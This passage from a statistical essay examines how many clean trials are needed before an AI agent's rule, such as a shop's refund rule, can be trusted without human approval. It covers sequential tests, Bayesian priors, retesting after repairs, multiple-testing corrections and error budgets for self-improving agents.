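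If the number of looks has no limit, the shares have to shrink fast enough to add up to α. Lanotte gives the nth look a share of 6α/(π²n²), which works because the sum of 1/n² over all positive whole numbers is π²/6. This schedule is safe but wasteful, because it uses most of the error level on looks that even a perfect record could not pass. With the refund rule's numbers, certification takes at least 125 clean trials, and the looks before that use 99.5% of the error level.

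Lanotte's simulations show the cost. At success rates of 89% and 89.9%, neither the exact test with this schedule nor a Hoeffding bound with the same schedule activated a bad proposal in 1,000 runs. When the true success rate was 98%, all the tests eventually activated the proposal, but the median number of results they needed was very different:

| Test | Median number of results at a 98% success rate |
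|---|---|
| Fixed-sample exact test, checked repeatedly | 54 |
| Exact test with error spending | 240 |
| Hoeffding bound with error spending | 1,461 |

The test that needed only 54 results made 190 errors, so its smaller sample is not an advantage. The gap between 240 and 1,461 arises because Hoeffding's inequality is loose when failures are rare, though the test that needs 1,461 also gives a guarantee that doesn't require independent results or a constant success rate. A half-stake bet, which was not among the tests, would need about 95 results on average at the same error level of 2.5%, so much of the 240 comes from the schedule and could be avoided without looking less often.

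### Misleading comparisons

Published claims about how much sequential tests save often compare sample sizes for different problems. Bhardwaj and colleagues write that Wald's test needs about 58 sessions to tell a success rate of 95% from one of 85%, while Hoeffding's inequality needs 184. But the 184 sessions are for estimating an unknown success rate to within 10 percentage points in either direction. An exact fixed-length test that only has to decide between 85% and 95% takes 76 sessions and allows six failures. It passes an 85% agent at most 5% of the time and rejects a 95% agent about 9% of the time. Most of the gap between 58 and 184 therefore doesn't come from checking results as they arrive.

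The paper's second comparison, about 300 sessions against 18,445 for a difference of one percentage point, is more misleading. The figure of 300 applies to telling a flawless agent from one that fails 1% of the time, which the ordinary exact test does with 299 sessions. By the paper's formula, Wald's test would need about 7,500 sessions to tell a success rate of 86% from one of 85%.

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) uses Wald's test to check whether an AI agent has got worse after an update. It reports that the test saves about 50% of trials in one place and 78% in another. Both figures could be right, because the saving depends on the fixed plan used for comparison and on how good the agent is. For the refund rule, Wald's test saves about 15% of trials when the rule is good and none when it is bad, compared with a fixed plan that stops at the second failure.

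### Does the reason for stopping matter?

Suppose two owners have each seen one failure in 46 trials. The first planned 46 trials. The second planned 29, saw a failure and decided to continue. By the exact test, the first owner may certify the rule at a tolerance of 10%, but the second may not, because the second owner's method passes a rule that fails 10% of the time with probability 7.2%. Yet the refunds were the same, and it seems odd that the owners' plans should change what the refunds show about the rule.

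Many Bayesians think the plan for when to stop shouldn't affect the conclusion. Both owners have the same posterior, because the decision to continue depended only on results they had already seen. Given those results, the probability of continuing is the same whatever the rule's failure rate, so it cancels out of Bayes' theorem. *Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios* (2015) makes this point about the Bayes factor, the number by which the data multiply the odds between two hypotheses. It calls stopping early "cheating" for anyone who uses p-values, but argues that an experimenter who reports a Bayes factor can't fool anyone by hiding when and why they stopped.

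The other side points to how often bad rules pass. The owner who used the record of earlier rules as a prior needed only fifteen clean trials to reach odds of 19 to 1 that the rule was good. About 95% of the rules certified this way will be good, as the posterior implies, however often the owner looks at the results. But each bad rule, which fails once in ten cases, has a 21% chance of passing.

Both figures are correct, and much of the dispute comes from confusing them. *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (Hendriksen, de Heide and Grünwald, 2018) distinguishes three meanings of the claim that Bayesian methods can handle early stopping: the posterior doesn't depend on the stopping rule, posterior odds are accurate on average over the prior, and the chance of a false alarm stays below a fixed limit. The first two hold for the owner with fifteen trials, but the chance of certifying a bad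 rule is four times the usual limit.

Even accuracy on average requires a prior that matches reality. de Heide and Grünwald (2017), in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, repeat a simulation by the psychologist Jeffrey Rouder, who had argued that early stopping does no harm. Rouder generated 20,000 datasets under each of two hypotheses and stopped each one when the odds reached 10 to 1 either way, or after 25 observations. The odds stayed accurate, but the simulation drew the true values from the same prior that the analysis used. In practice people often choose a prior because it is standard or convenient, and de Heide and Grünwald show that stopping early can then make the odds wrong for particular true values.

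In the refund example, suppose the owner uses the uniform prior and stops when the posterior probability that the failure rate is at most 10% first reaches 95%. If the agent's rules all fail slightly more than 10% of the time, about 12% of them will still pass within 88 trials, and every one of those certificates will be false despite a posterior probability of at least 95%.

The first claim fails for some standard priors. Jeffreys' prior is Beta(½, ½) for a fixed number of trials, but Beta(0, ½) for a plan that continues until a set number of failures. Two owners who follow Jeffreys' rule can therefore get different posteriors from the same refunds if their plans differed.

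A certificate must be judged first by its false-alarm rate, because it is meant to limit the chance that any given bad rule passes, however common bad rules are. An owner also has good reason to look at the posterior if the prior comes from a long and honest record of similar rules, rather than being chosen for convenience.

The owner can use a prior and keep the guarantee. Ramdas and colleagues show that if a bettor spreads the starting dollar over several possible failure rates according to a prior, the money at any moment equals the Bayes factor against the rate being tested. Suppose the owner spreads it evenly over all rates from 0% to 10% and bets against 10%. The Bayes factor passes 20 after 43 refunds with no failures. If the owner certifies the rule only once the Bayes factor passes 20, the chance of certifying a rule that fails 10% of the time or more is at most 5%, whenever the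 owner stops. If the prior is wrong, the owner may have to check more refunds, but the 5% limit still holds.

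## The same record judged by each method, and where to set the bar

The table shows how many clean trials each method requires at three tolerances, with an error level of 5%. Wald's test also needs a lower failure rate that counts as good, set here at a tenth of the tolerance. The last column gives each method's result, at a tolerance of 10%, for a record of 50 refunds in which only the 10th was wrong.

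| Method | 10% | 5% | 1% | Verdict on 50 trials with one failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeffreys prior | 18 | 38 | 191 | Certify (bound 7.6%) |
| Uniform prior | 28 | 58 | 298 | Certify (bound 9.0%) |
| Exact bound | 29 | 59 | 299 | Certify (bound 9.1%), if the owner planned 50 trials and allowed one failure |
| Rule of three | 30 | 60 | 300 | None, because the formula needs a clean run |
| Wald's test | 31 | 63 | 320 | Keep testing; six more successes would be enough |
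| Half-stake bet | 56 | 116 | 595 | Keep testing; 20 more successes would be enough |
| Hoeffding | 150 | 600 | 14,979 | Do not certify (bound 19.3%) |

Some of these gaps are purely mathematical. The rule of three rounds the exact answer up, and Hoeffding's inequality gives a looser bound from the same record. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that the exact interval always lies inside Hoeffding's. The inequality shows that if the true failure rate were at the upper end of Hoeffding's interval, such a good record would be rarer than the error level allows, so the exact calculation must rule that rate out too. When failures and successes are about equally common, which is the least favourable case, both intervals narrow at the same pace as trials accumulate. The gap between them widens when failures are rare.

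The other differences in trial counts come from the question each method answers. Littlewood and Wright (1997) prove in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* that the exact test and the uniform prior differ by one trial, however many failures the record contains. Yet the exact test limits how often bad rules pass, while the uniform prior is used to calculate the probability that this particular rule is bad. Wald's test and the half-stake bet need extra trials because they let the owner check the record after every refund and continue after a failure. Jeffreys' prior needs fewer trials only because it treats very low failure rates as more likely from the start. At a tolerance of 1%, switching to it from the exact test reduces the requirement by 108 trials without providing any more evidence about refunds.

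### Setting the bar from costs

The owner can set the tolerance by dividing the cost of asking by the cost of a failure. Suppose a wrong refund costs the shop $50 and asking the owner takes $1 worth of time. If the rule fails at rate p, relying on it costs an average of 50p dollars per request, which is less than the $1 cost of asking when p is below 2%.

The exact test needs 149 clean trials to certify the rule at 2%. But an owner who only wants the cheaper option for the next request can use the average failure rate instead of an upper bound. Under the uniform prior, the chance that the next refund is wrong after n clean trials is 1/(n + 2), so the expected loss is $50/(n + 2). After 48 clean trials, this equals the $1 cost of asking. After 49, it falls to 98 cents, so the owner should rely on the rule. The exact bound is still 5.9% at that point, but the expected-cost method averages over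 failure rates both above and below 2%.

The answer depends heavily on the prior. Jeffreys' prior justifies reliance after 25 clean trials, and the sceptical prior, Beta(2, 1), after 98. If the prior is the record of earlier rules, in which four in five failed once in a thousand cases and the rest once in ten, a single clean trial is enough, although there would still be an 18% chance that the released rule fails one time in ten.

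That result looks reckless because the calculation treats the next request as the last one. The shop will receive about 2,400 more over the next year, and each check also helps the owner decide what to do with the rest. Under the uniform prior, releasing the rule after 49 clean trials has an expected cost of $2,353 over those 2,400 requests, only $47 less than checking them all.

Suppose the owner checks another 100 and releases the rule only if all are right. There is a one in three chance (50/150) that they all are, in which case the expected loss drops to 33 cents per request. Otherwise the owner goes on asking. The total expected cost, including the 100 checks, is $1,887. This comparison assumes that nobody would notice the agent's mistakes after release. If someone noticed wrong refunds quickly, the owner could withdraw a bad rule and would lose less by releasing it early.

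The expected-cost rule also treats one $50,000 loss as equal to a thousand $50 losses, although the shop may survive only the small ones. Even if money could measure every harm, the rule would rarely release a very dangerous action. If a failure cost $1 million and asking cost $1, the rule with a uniform prior would require 999,999 clean trials, which would take this shop more than 400 years.

The error level can come from consequences too. Kaur calls the cost of releasing an unsafe system, divided by the cost of an unnecessary delay, the *loss ratio*, L. If O is the prior odds that the system is unsafe, it should go into use only when the likelihood ratio of the test result is at most

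1/(L × O)

With a loss ratio of 100 and even prior odds, the threshold is 0.01. Distinguishing a failure rate of 0.01% from one of 0.005% at that threshold takes 92,097 trials without a failure, about a hundred times as many as distinguishing 1% from 0.5%.

This also shows when the conventional 5% error level is appropriate. If a good rule almost never fails, the likelihood ratio of a clean run is roughly the chance that a bad rule passes, so the threshold on that ratio can serve as the error level. An error level of 5% then suits an owner who starts with even odds that the rule is good and considers certifying a bad rule 20 times as harmful as failing to certify a good one. If the owner considers it 100 times as harmful, the error level should be 1%.

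### What a 99% bound leaves open

Raising the confidence to 99% doesn't settle how much harm to expect. Littlewood and Wright discuss the protection system of a nuclear reactor, for which 4,603 simulated emergencies without a failure would give 99% confidence that it fails less than once in a thousand demands. They call it "dangerously misleading" to treat one in a thousand as the actual rate from then on, because in the remaining 1% of cases the failure rate could be anywhere between one in a thousand and certainty, and the bound gives no information about where in that range it lies.

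If that 1% belonged to systems that always fail, the average failure rate could be as high as 1.1%, eleven times the target. A system that always fails would not have passed the test, but taking that into account requires a full posterior distribution, and the bound is only one point on it.

They therefore prefer a requirement about future use, such as a 99% chance of no failure in the next 46 demands. Under a uniform prior, 4,602 clean demands meet that requirement. The same record gives about a 90% chance of no failure in the next 500 demands and 82% for the next 1,000.

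The choice of requirement matters even more when the record contains a failure. The 99% bound on the failure rate then needs 6,635 demands in total, but the prediction about 46 future demands needs 9,229. A single failure greatly raises the estimated chance of future failures, and the bound only partly reflects that.

### From one use to many

A rule with failure rate p fails at least once in m independent uses with probability

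1 − (1 − p)ᵐ

| Failure rate per use | 10 uses | 200 uses (a month) | 2,400 uses (a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 87% | Almost certain |
| 0.1% | 1% | 18% | 91% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 2% | 21% |

*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* gives a similar example for coding agents. At a failure rate of 0.5%, an agent that takes 1,000 unattended actions is expected to fail about five times and has a 99.3% chance of failing at least once. The paper recommends working backwards from a quarterly failure budget to the number of trials.

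Suppose the shop's owner wants at most a 10% chance of any wrong refund in a month. The failure rate can then be at most 0.053%, and the exact test requires 5,687 clean trials to certify that, or more than two years of checking. If the owner instead wants a 90% predicted chance of a month without errors, the uniform prior requires 1,799 clean trials, or nine months. Most small shops would sensibly accept a few wrong refunds.

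### Different bars for different actions

A single threshold for everything an agent does will be too strict for some actions and too lax for others. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends matching human oversight to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, and relaxing approval requirements as agents demonstrate reliability. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) sketches how a bank might do this. The system would carry out small, reversible actions alone, and staff would review intermediate ones afterwards. A person would have to approve actions above a certain amount in advance, and some actions would remain prohibited. The paper leaves the amounts for future work.

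*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* lets each operator set the tolerances for 20 of its 33 classes of action and fixes the other 13 at zero. For those 13, which include deploying software, changing access rights and deleting a code repository, an agent must ask for permission every time, however good its record. The released software enforces this rule, but it still applies the flat threshold of ten clean approvals to the other 20 classes.

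One test gives a rough idea of how much such permanent checks would slow people down. The researchers gave a live agent the instructions for 53 published add-ons, all of which included an action from the 13 classes. The agent attempted such an action with 23 of them, and the software stopped it every time. The software interrupted the agent 170 times in all. An operator who let ordinary commands run unattended would have avoided 145 of those interruptions, leaving 25, or about one for every two add-ons. These figures come from one agent installing software, and other work could involve far more of the forbidden actions.

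Jarmak also always requires approval for irreversible actions with wide effects, and keeps a separate record for each class of action. Hundreds of clean service restarts are no evidence that an agent can safely replace the passwords and keys that other programs depend on. When failures are rare but severe, an organisation may never accumulate enough cases to justify release, even if every case goes well.

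Setting tolerances by severity works only if the record distinguishes between types of failure. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a safety monitor that can fail by braking needlessly or by missing a real danger. It shows that a log that counts failures without recording their type can lead even an assessor who tries to use it cautiously to dangerously optimistic conclusions. The shop's owner should likewise record the amount and cause of each wrong refund, because a count of two errors could mean two refunds for late returns or two payments to a thief.

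A longer clean run isn't the only way to meet a strict tolerance. *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes pairing a complex system with a much simpler one that can bring everything to a safe state. Engineers test the complex system to estimate its failure rate, A. The simple system may be free of faults altogether, and they estimate the probability, B, that it is not. If C is the probability that something defeats both at once, such as a misunderstood requirement, the chance of a dangerous failure is at most about

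C + (1 − C) × A × B

In the chapter's example, A and B are each one in a thousand and C is one in 100,000. The result is 1.1 in 100,000, and nearly all of it comes from the shared causes.

The refund agent could also have a simple partner, a short program that checks the shop's database to confirm that the order belongs to the customer, has not already been refunded and is still within the return period. If any check fails, the program sends the request to the owner, which is a safe state. Suppose the rule fails in 1% of cases, the program has a 5% chance of containing a fault, and a database error makes both fail in 0.1% of cases. The combined failure rate is then at most about 0.15%. A second language model would be a poor substitute because it would be hard to argue that it might be free of faults.

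### Releasing a rule for a limited time

All these thresholds separate checking from permanent release, but the owner could also release a rule for a limited number of uses. In Weber and Taneja's design, an agent first only observes, then drafts work that a person reviews in full, then proposes actions that a person approves, and finally acts alone under continuous monitoring. These stages don't determine how much unsupervised use a given record can justify.

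Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, describe *confidence bootstrapping* for self-driving vehicles, in which a period of safe use justifies a limited further period, which, if it also goes well, justifies a longer one. The assessor must begin with some confidence, based on evidence such as code checks and simulations, that the system has no dangerous faults. Like other conservative Bayesian methods, theirs assumes the worst about the rest of the prior.

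Suppose the owner is 82% sure that the agent and its checking program together never pay a wrong refund, and they have handled 100 requests correctly. A fault that causes frequent failures would probably have caused one already, while a fault that causes very rare failures probably won't cause one in the next 100 requests. The worst case is a fault with about an even chance of causing a failure in any 100 requests. The chance that such a fault exists, caused no failure in the first 100 requests and causes one in the next 100 is about 18% × ½ × ½ = 4.5%. Dividing by the 91% chance of a clean first hundred gives a 4.9% chance of a failure in the next 100.

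The result depends only on the ratio of future use to past use. The table gives the initial confidence an assessor needs for a 95% chance of no failure in the next period.

| Next period compared with past safe use | Initial confidence in freedom from faults |
|---|---|
| One fifth as long | 50% |
| Equally long | 82% |
| Five times as long | 92% |
| A hundred times as long | 95% |

After 100 clean requests, the owner could therefore release the agent for 100 more, then 200, then 400. The 5% limit applies to each stage separately, but the chance that a failure ever occurs is at most the initial 18%, since a system without faults never fails. The last row of the table shows that when the next period is a hundred times as long as the record, nearly all the confidence has to come from what the assessor believed beforehand.

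Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014) suggest in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* that similar reasoning explains how regulators can approve new aircraft. The fleet of a successful type may make hundreds of millions of flights, while flight tests before approval might provide a thousand. That test record is too small to support a prediction for the fleet's whole lifetime, but combined with strong confidence in the software's design, it can support one for the first six months, when only a few aircraft are flying. The record from those months can then support a prediction for a larger fleet.

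The allowance is an amount of use, so growth uses it up faster. Bishop and colleagues calculate that a record that justifies another five years for a fleet of constant size justifies only about 1.45 years after one year of steady growth. In one simulation, a company runs five pilot vehicles for two years and then adds ten a month. The period it can be confident about drops to 10 months when production starts. If it adds only three vehicles a month for the first year, the period drops to 15.4 months. The shop's owner should likewise release the agent for a set number of refunds rather than a set number of weeks, because a holiday sale could use up a month's allowance in a few days.

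*SCSC Talk* (2022), a lecture on self-driving vehicles, criticizes this approach. It argues that extending road use on the basis of accident-free driving alone, or of an argument that the system is "probably perfect", exposes the public to undue risk. It proposes basing each extension on a full safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe.

The objection is strongest when nobody can justify the initial confidence. If the owner claims to be 82% sure but has grounds for only 50%, the worst-case chance of failure in the second hundred requests is 17% instead of 5%. For systems that are unlikely to be free of faults, such as the refund agent, Bishop and colleagues replace "no faults" with a failure rate low enough to add almost nothing to the risk over the next period. If the owner is 82% sure that the failure rate is at most one in 100,000, allowing for that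 rate adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the risk over 100 requests.

Under this method, a single failure removes all confidence in the system, because a system that has failed cannot be free of faults. Bishop and colleagues consider this reasonable for a vehicle in its first months, when even one serious accident would be a strong warning. They acknowledge that it is unsuitable for a system in long use, since even a good one will eventually fail.

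## Trying again and trying many rules

Many systems that count confirmations reset the count to zero after a failure and then let it climb again. The phone agent of Wan and colleagues does this with a target of two. A bad rule therefore gets as many attempts as it needs to reach the target, which makes the reset less strict than it looks.

Suppose the owner releases the refund rule after n successes in a row and restarts the count after every failure. Let Eₙ be the average number of trials this takes. The rule must first reach n − 1 in a row, which takes Eₙ₋₁ trials on average, and then go through one more trial. With probability 1 − p that trial succeeds and the count is complete. With probability p it fails and the whole wait starts again. So

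Eₙ = Eₙ₋₁ + 1 + pEₙ

which rearranges to Eₙ = (Eₙ₋₁ + 1)/(1 − p). Starting from E₀ = 0 and adding up the steps gives

Eₙ = ((1 − p)⁻ⁿ − 1)/p

| True failure rate | Chance that the first ten trials all succeed | Average number of trials until ten successes in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 11 |
| 10% | 35% | 19 |
| 20% | 11% | 42 |
| 30% | 3% | 115 |
| 50% | 0.1% | 2,046 |

A rule that is wrong one time in five will usually fail its first attempt at ten correct decisions in a row. If the count can restart after each failure, the rule succeeds after about 42 requests on average, which is six days of refunds at this shop. It has a 93% chance of succeeding within 100 requests and an over 99% chance within a month. By the time it succeeds, the full record contains about eight failures on average, and an owner who looked at all of it would see at once that the rule is bad.

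Requiring a longer run of successes delays bad rules, but they still pass eventually. If the owner asks for 299 successes in a row, a rule that fails in 0.1% of cases needs 349 trials on average to pass. A rule that fails in 1% of cases needs 1,919, or a little under ten months of trials, and one that fails in 2% needs almost nine years.

### Retesting after a repair

Restarting the count makes more sense if someone has repaired the rule, since the old successes then belong to a different rule. Littlewood and Wright studied this case for the reactor protection system that had to handle 4,603 simulated emergencies without a failure. The regulator would not license a system with a known fault, so any failure would require a repair. One proposal was to treat the repaired system as completely new and repeat the test.

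This ignores the failure, which is evidence against the system, as well as the earlier successes, so it is less conservative than it sounds. Even without repairs, a system that kept taking the same test would eventually pass.

Littlewood and Wright instead start from a uniform prior and keep updating the same posterior after the repair. The posterior depends only on how many demands the system has received and how many it failed, so they can list the required totals in advance: 4,602 demands with no failure, 6,635 with one, 8,402 with two and 10,041 with three. After a failure, the engineers subtract the demands already run from the next total to find how many more to run. The table shows the result after one failure, both for this requirement and for a 99% chance of no failure in the next 46 demands.

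| First failure on demand | Further clean demands for 99% probability that the rate is below 0.001 | Further clean demands for 99% chance of no failure in the next 46 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,634 | 9,228 |
| 1,000 | 5,635 | 8,229 |
| 2,033 | 4,602 | 7,196 |
| 4,602 | 2,033 | 4,627 |

An early failure suggests a poor system, perhaps because the developers worked badly or the design is too complicated, and it takes a longer clean run to outweigh that. A failure on the last demand comes after thousands of successes, which still count in the system's favour. (For a failure on demand 1,200, the paper prints 5,335 further demands, a slip for 5,435.)

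In the right-hand column, the next test is always longer than the original 4,602 demands. Each failure adds about 4,627 demands to the required total, slightly more than the length of that test. Littlewood and Wright see this penalty for every failed test as another reason to prefer requirements about future use.

For the refund rule, with a tolerance of 1% and a probability of 95%, the first kind of requirement takes a total of 298 trials with no failures, 472 with one and 627 with two. If the rule fails on trial 50 and the agent repairs it, the owner needs 422 further clean trials. If it fails on trial 290 instead, the owner needs 182.

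Whether 182 is enough depends on the repair. Littlewood and Wright assume that the failure rate is the same before and after it. They defend giving no credit for the repair because some software faults cause so few failures that removing one barely helps. They also admit that their model leaves out repairs that introduce a serious new fault. For example, an agent that rewrites its refund rule to check who placed the order might drop the condition about the return period. An owner who cannot rule out a new fault like this should require the number from the table or a complete new test, whichever is longer.

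Carrying the record forward also doesn't keep the chance of false certification at 5% if the repairs achieve nothing, because the owner is then rechecking an unchanged rule after every refund. At a tolerance of 10%, a rule that fails in 10% of cases has the same 11.5% chance of passing before its fifth failure. If the owner restarts from zero after each failure and keeps the target at 29, the chance is 21.4%.

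The position of a failure is informative only if the cases come in random order. In the reactor tests, the engineers found it convenient to run the simulated emergencies in batches, grouped by type of accident. Littlewood and Wright point out that the engineers then have to finish the whole batch of tests before counting failures, because the first failure in the grouped order might not have come first in a random order. An owner who checks all the simple refunds first has the same problem.

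### A hundred candidates

An agent that learns from every conversation will propose many rules. Suppose it proposes 100 that each fail slightly more than 1% of the time, and the owner tests each one separately with 299 trials at a tolerance of 1%. Each rule has about a 5% chance of passing, so about five pass, and the chance that at least one passes is over 99%. Worse rules pass less often. If all 100 failed 2% of the time, the chance that any passed would be 21%.

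Much more than 5% of the certificates can be false. Suppose ten of the 100 rules fail once in a thousand cases and the other 90 have failure rates just above the tolerance. On average, 7.4 of the good rules and 4.5 of the bad ones pass, so more than a third of the certified rules are bad.

Picking the candidate that tests best out of many causes a related problem. Suppose the agent drafts 100 wordings of one refund rule, each wrong in 20% of cases, and tries each on ten old requests. If the results are independent, about 11 wordings will get all ten right by luck, and the agent will recommend one of those. Its ten successes are almost no evidence that it is reliable, because at least one of the 100 wordings was nearly certain to get all ten right.

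The simplest remedy is to choose a rule with one set of cases and test it with another. The agent can use the old requests in any way, as long as it fixes a single wording before the owner tests it on 299 new requests. Because the owner tests only one candidate on the new requests, the error level is still 5% however many others the agent discarded.

If the owner wants to certify several rules, or has no fresh cases to spare, the usual tool is the *union bound*. The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances. If the owner tests each of 100 rules at an error level of 0.05/100, the chance that at least one bad rule passes is at most 5%. Statisticians call this a Bonferroni correction. It works even if the owner tests all the rules on the same requests, because the union bound doesn't require the tests to be independent.

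The correction adds fewer trials than one might expect, because the number each rule needs grows with the logarithm of the number of rules. At a tolerance of 1%, each rule now needs 757 clean trials instead of 299. But good rules are also less likely to pass the longer test. A rule that fails once in a thousand cases passes 47% of the time, down from 74%.

Proving that no candidate works can also take more cases when the set of candidates is more complex. Cieślak and Czyżewski (2026), in *The Price of Choice in Selective Prediction*, consider a vendor who claims that some setting on a fixed menu makes a product accurate enough. To refute this, an auditor has to show that every setting fails. The auditor doesn't need to correct for testing many settings, because if the claim is true, some particular setting meets the standard, and the auditor can wrongly refute the claim only by failing that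 setting. Yet for the menus they analyse, the number of cases the auditor needs grows roughly in proportion to the menu's complexity, because on a richer menu at least one bad setting is more likely to look good by luck.

An agent that invents wordings as it goes may have no fixed list of them to count. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, propose two conditions for accepting a change. The change must improve the score on separate data by a set margin, and the whole family of predictors the agent could reach must stay below a complexity limit. They prove that without some such limit, an agent can make a task unlearnable through changes that each looked like an improvement.

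### Choosing a threshold for hospital alarms

*Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (Syed and Yasaei, 2026) measures how much is lost by making such a correction on a real problem. It uses 5,037 intensive-care alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous heart rhythm. Experts had judged 71% of the alarms to be false. A neural network estimates the probability that each alarm is genuine, and a policy silences the alarms with low estimates. Each silenced alarm is a trial, and a genuine one counts as a failure. The researchers wanted 95% confidence that at most 5% of silenced alarms were genuine.

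Someone has to choose the threshold below which the policy silences an alarm. The researchers compared three ways of choosing among 59 thresholds, in 15 runs with different data splits and random seeds.

| How the program chose a threshold | Runs in which it found one | Runs within the 5% limit on new alarms | False alarms silenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed failure rate at most 5% | 15 | 5 | 82.8% |
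| Exact bound at most 5%, no correction | 14 | 11 | 71.7% |
| Exact bound at most 5%, corrected for 59 candidates | 14 | 14 | 57.3% |

The exact bound alone was not enough, because the program computed it for all 59 thresholds and then chose the most attractive one that passed. The 15 runs share the same alarms, so they are not independent confirmations, but the order of the results matches the theory.

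The researchers had originally planned a much larger set of 885 candidates, which combined the 59 thresholds with 15 levels of a second score for signal quality. Dividing the error level by 885 raises the number of failure-free cases needed for a 5% tolerance from 59 to 191. In a stricter version of the experiment, the program had to choose a policy using about half the available alarms and confirm it on the rest. It succeeded in only 1 of 15 runs with 885 candidates, 7 with 30, and 1 with three. Adding candidates increases the number of failure-free cases needed, but a very small set may not include a good policy.

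When the program chose the set of candidates itself, using only the first half of the alarms, it succeeded in 8 of 15 runs. The best fixed set, which had 30 candidates, succeeded in 7. This is weak evidence that the new method is better, because the difference is one run and Syed and Yasaei devised the method after seeing how badly the set of 885 candidates had done. The improvement over 885 candidates is much clearer. Syed and Yasaei estimate that certifying every run with 885 candidates would take about 4,000 alarms, and they had 1,555 for choosing and testing. These figures treat alarms as independent, although recordings contributed more than two each on average.

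The owner can avoid the correction by listing the candidates in a fixed order beforehand, testing each at the full 5% level, and stopping at the first one that fails. A false certificate is then possible only if the first bad candidate on the list passes its test, which happens at most 5% of the time.

Starting with the most cautious threshold was a mistake for these alarms, though it seems natural. Of 18 runs (the 15 above and three on another division of the data), 15 had a lowest threshold that silenced no alarms. With no trials, the probability of a clean run is (1 − p)⁰ = 1 for every failure rate p, so no failure rate can be ruled out and the upper bound is 100%. In those runs, the procedure stopped at its first step, whatever the error level. An earlier version of the researchers' software started this way and certified nothing in 45 attempts.

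The shop could make the same mistake by testing refund limits of $1, $5, $10 and $20 in that order. If no customer asks for less than $1, testing stops at the $1 limit, even if hundreds of refunds under $20 have gone well. The list has to start with a limit that covers enough cases to pass.

### Keeping every change that scores higher

With a fixed list of candidates, the owner at least knows how many there are, but agents that rewrite their own instructions keep proposing changes. The usual practice is to keep any change that raises the score on a small set of problems.

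ZayxShawn's first experiment with a betting test included one real improvement, but a second included no large one. ZayxShawn gave school mathematics problems to three small Qwen2.5 language models, with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, and had another model suggest edits to the small models' instructions. The small models' answers varied randomly from one attempt to the next. ZayxShawn tested each edit on the same 40 problems and used a separate set of 120 only to measure whether the edits had really helped.

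| Model | Changes kept per run, usual practice | Share that did not help | Changes kept per run, betting test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20.7 | 82% | 0.3 |
| 1.5 billion | 15.3 | 72% | 0.3 |
| 3 billion | 13.3 | 100% | 0.0 |

The smallest model lost 4.9 percentage points of accuracy from these changes, while the largest finished with the same accuracy it started with. The exact shares are uncertain because each model had only three runs and accuracy was measured on 120 problems, and some edits labelled useless may have helped slightly. But the difference between 13 or more changes and fewer than one is too large to be measurement noise.

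The betting test was also slower to detect small gains. In a version of the first experiment where the real improvement was worth 18 points, the usual practice gained all 18, but 17% of the changes it kept were harmful. The betting test gained 14 and kept no useless changes.

The 5% guarantee covers only one change at a time. ZayxShawn tried a correction to cover the whole run, but at the strictest setting it missed the real improvement entirely, and the paper recommends leaving the correction out. The guarantee also assumes that reusing the same 40 problems does not favour later candidates, although the agent may have shaped those candidates to fit the problems. ZayxShawn leaves this assumption to experiment and does not claim to prove it.

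### An error budget for the whole history

Wu and colleagues limit the chance that an AI system ever adopts a change that is no improvement, however long it runs. They treat the 5% as a budget and give each test a share of it. For the kth test, one suitable share is

αₖ = 0.05/(k(k + 1))

Since 1/(k(k + 1)) equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), neighbouring terms cancel when we add the shares, and the total never exceeds 0.05. By the union bound, the chance of any false acceptance is then at most 5%. The proof allows each proposal to depend on everything that happened before, as long as the system fixes the candidate and its share before collecting the test data.

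Every test uses up its share, even if it fails or stops halfway. The count must also carry over when the software restarts. Otherwise the system would get a new 5% with every restart, just as the resetting counter gives a bad rule a new chance after every failure.

The table below shows the budget for refund rules with a tolerance of 1%. The last column is for a rule that fails once in a thousand cases.

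| Test number | Error level | Clean trials needed | Chance that the good rule passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 368 | 69% |
| 2 | 0.83% | 477 | 62% |
| 3 | 0.42% | 546 | 58% |
| 10 | 0.045% | 766 | 46% |
| 100 | 0.0005% | 1,216 | 30% |

An owner who knows there will be exactly 100 rules can split the budget evenly and require 757 clean trials for each rule. The shrinking shares are for an owner who doesn't know when the agent will stop.

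The table also shows how to make the resetting counter safe. The target starts at 368 and rises to 477 after one failure, 546 after two, and so on. With these targets, a bad version of the rule has at most a 5% chance of ever passing. This holds even if a repair makes the rule worse, because the owner tests each version only on cases that arrive after the repair. This method takes more trials than Littlewood and Wright's table when the failure comes late, but it doesn't require trusting the agent's repairs.

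Wu and colleagues tested the error budget in simulations with 2,000 histories of 40 rounds each. In one set, the system adjusted a program for numerical integration and screened each change on eight sampled problems to decide whether to test it fully. When the system adopted every change that passed the screening, 76.5% of histories included at least one adopted change that was no improvement. With the error budget, none of the 2,000 histories did, and the final success rate was 77.66% instead of 75.82%. Using the budget took about nine times as many evaluations.

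But an ordinary test at 5% for every change also made no errors there, ended at 77.68% and needed slightly fewer evaluations. In a second set of simulations, 3.35% to 3.95% of histories contained a false acceptance with the ordinary test, compared with 0.15% to 0.20% with the budget. Nearly all the wrongly accepted changes had no effect, and harmful ones were accepted in at most one history in 2,000. The system with the budget ended with lower performance because it rejected more real improvements.

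The ordinary test stayed below 5% over a whole history partly because the simulation gave it few chances to fail. Under the stated settings, only about four useless changes per history would pass the screening and reach the test. A system that tested hundreds would not have this protection.

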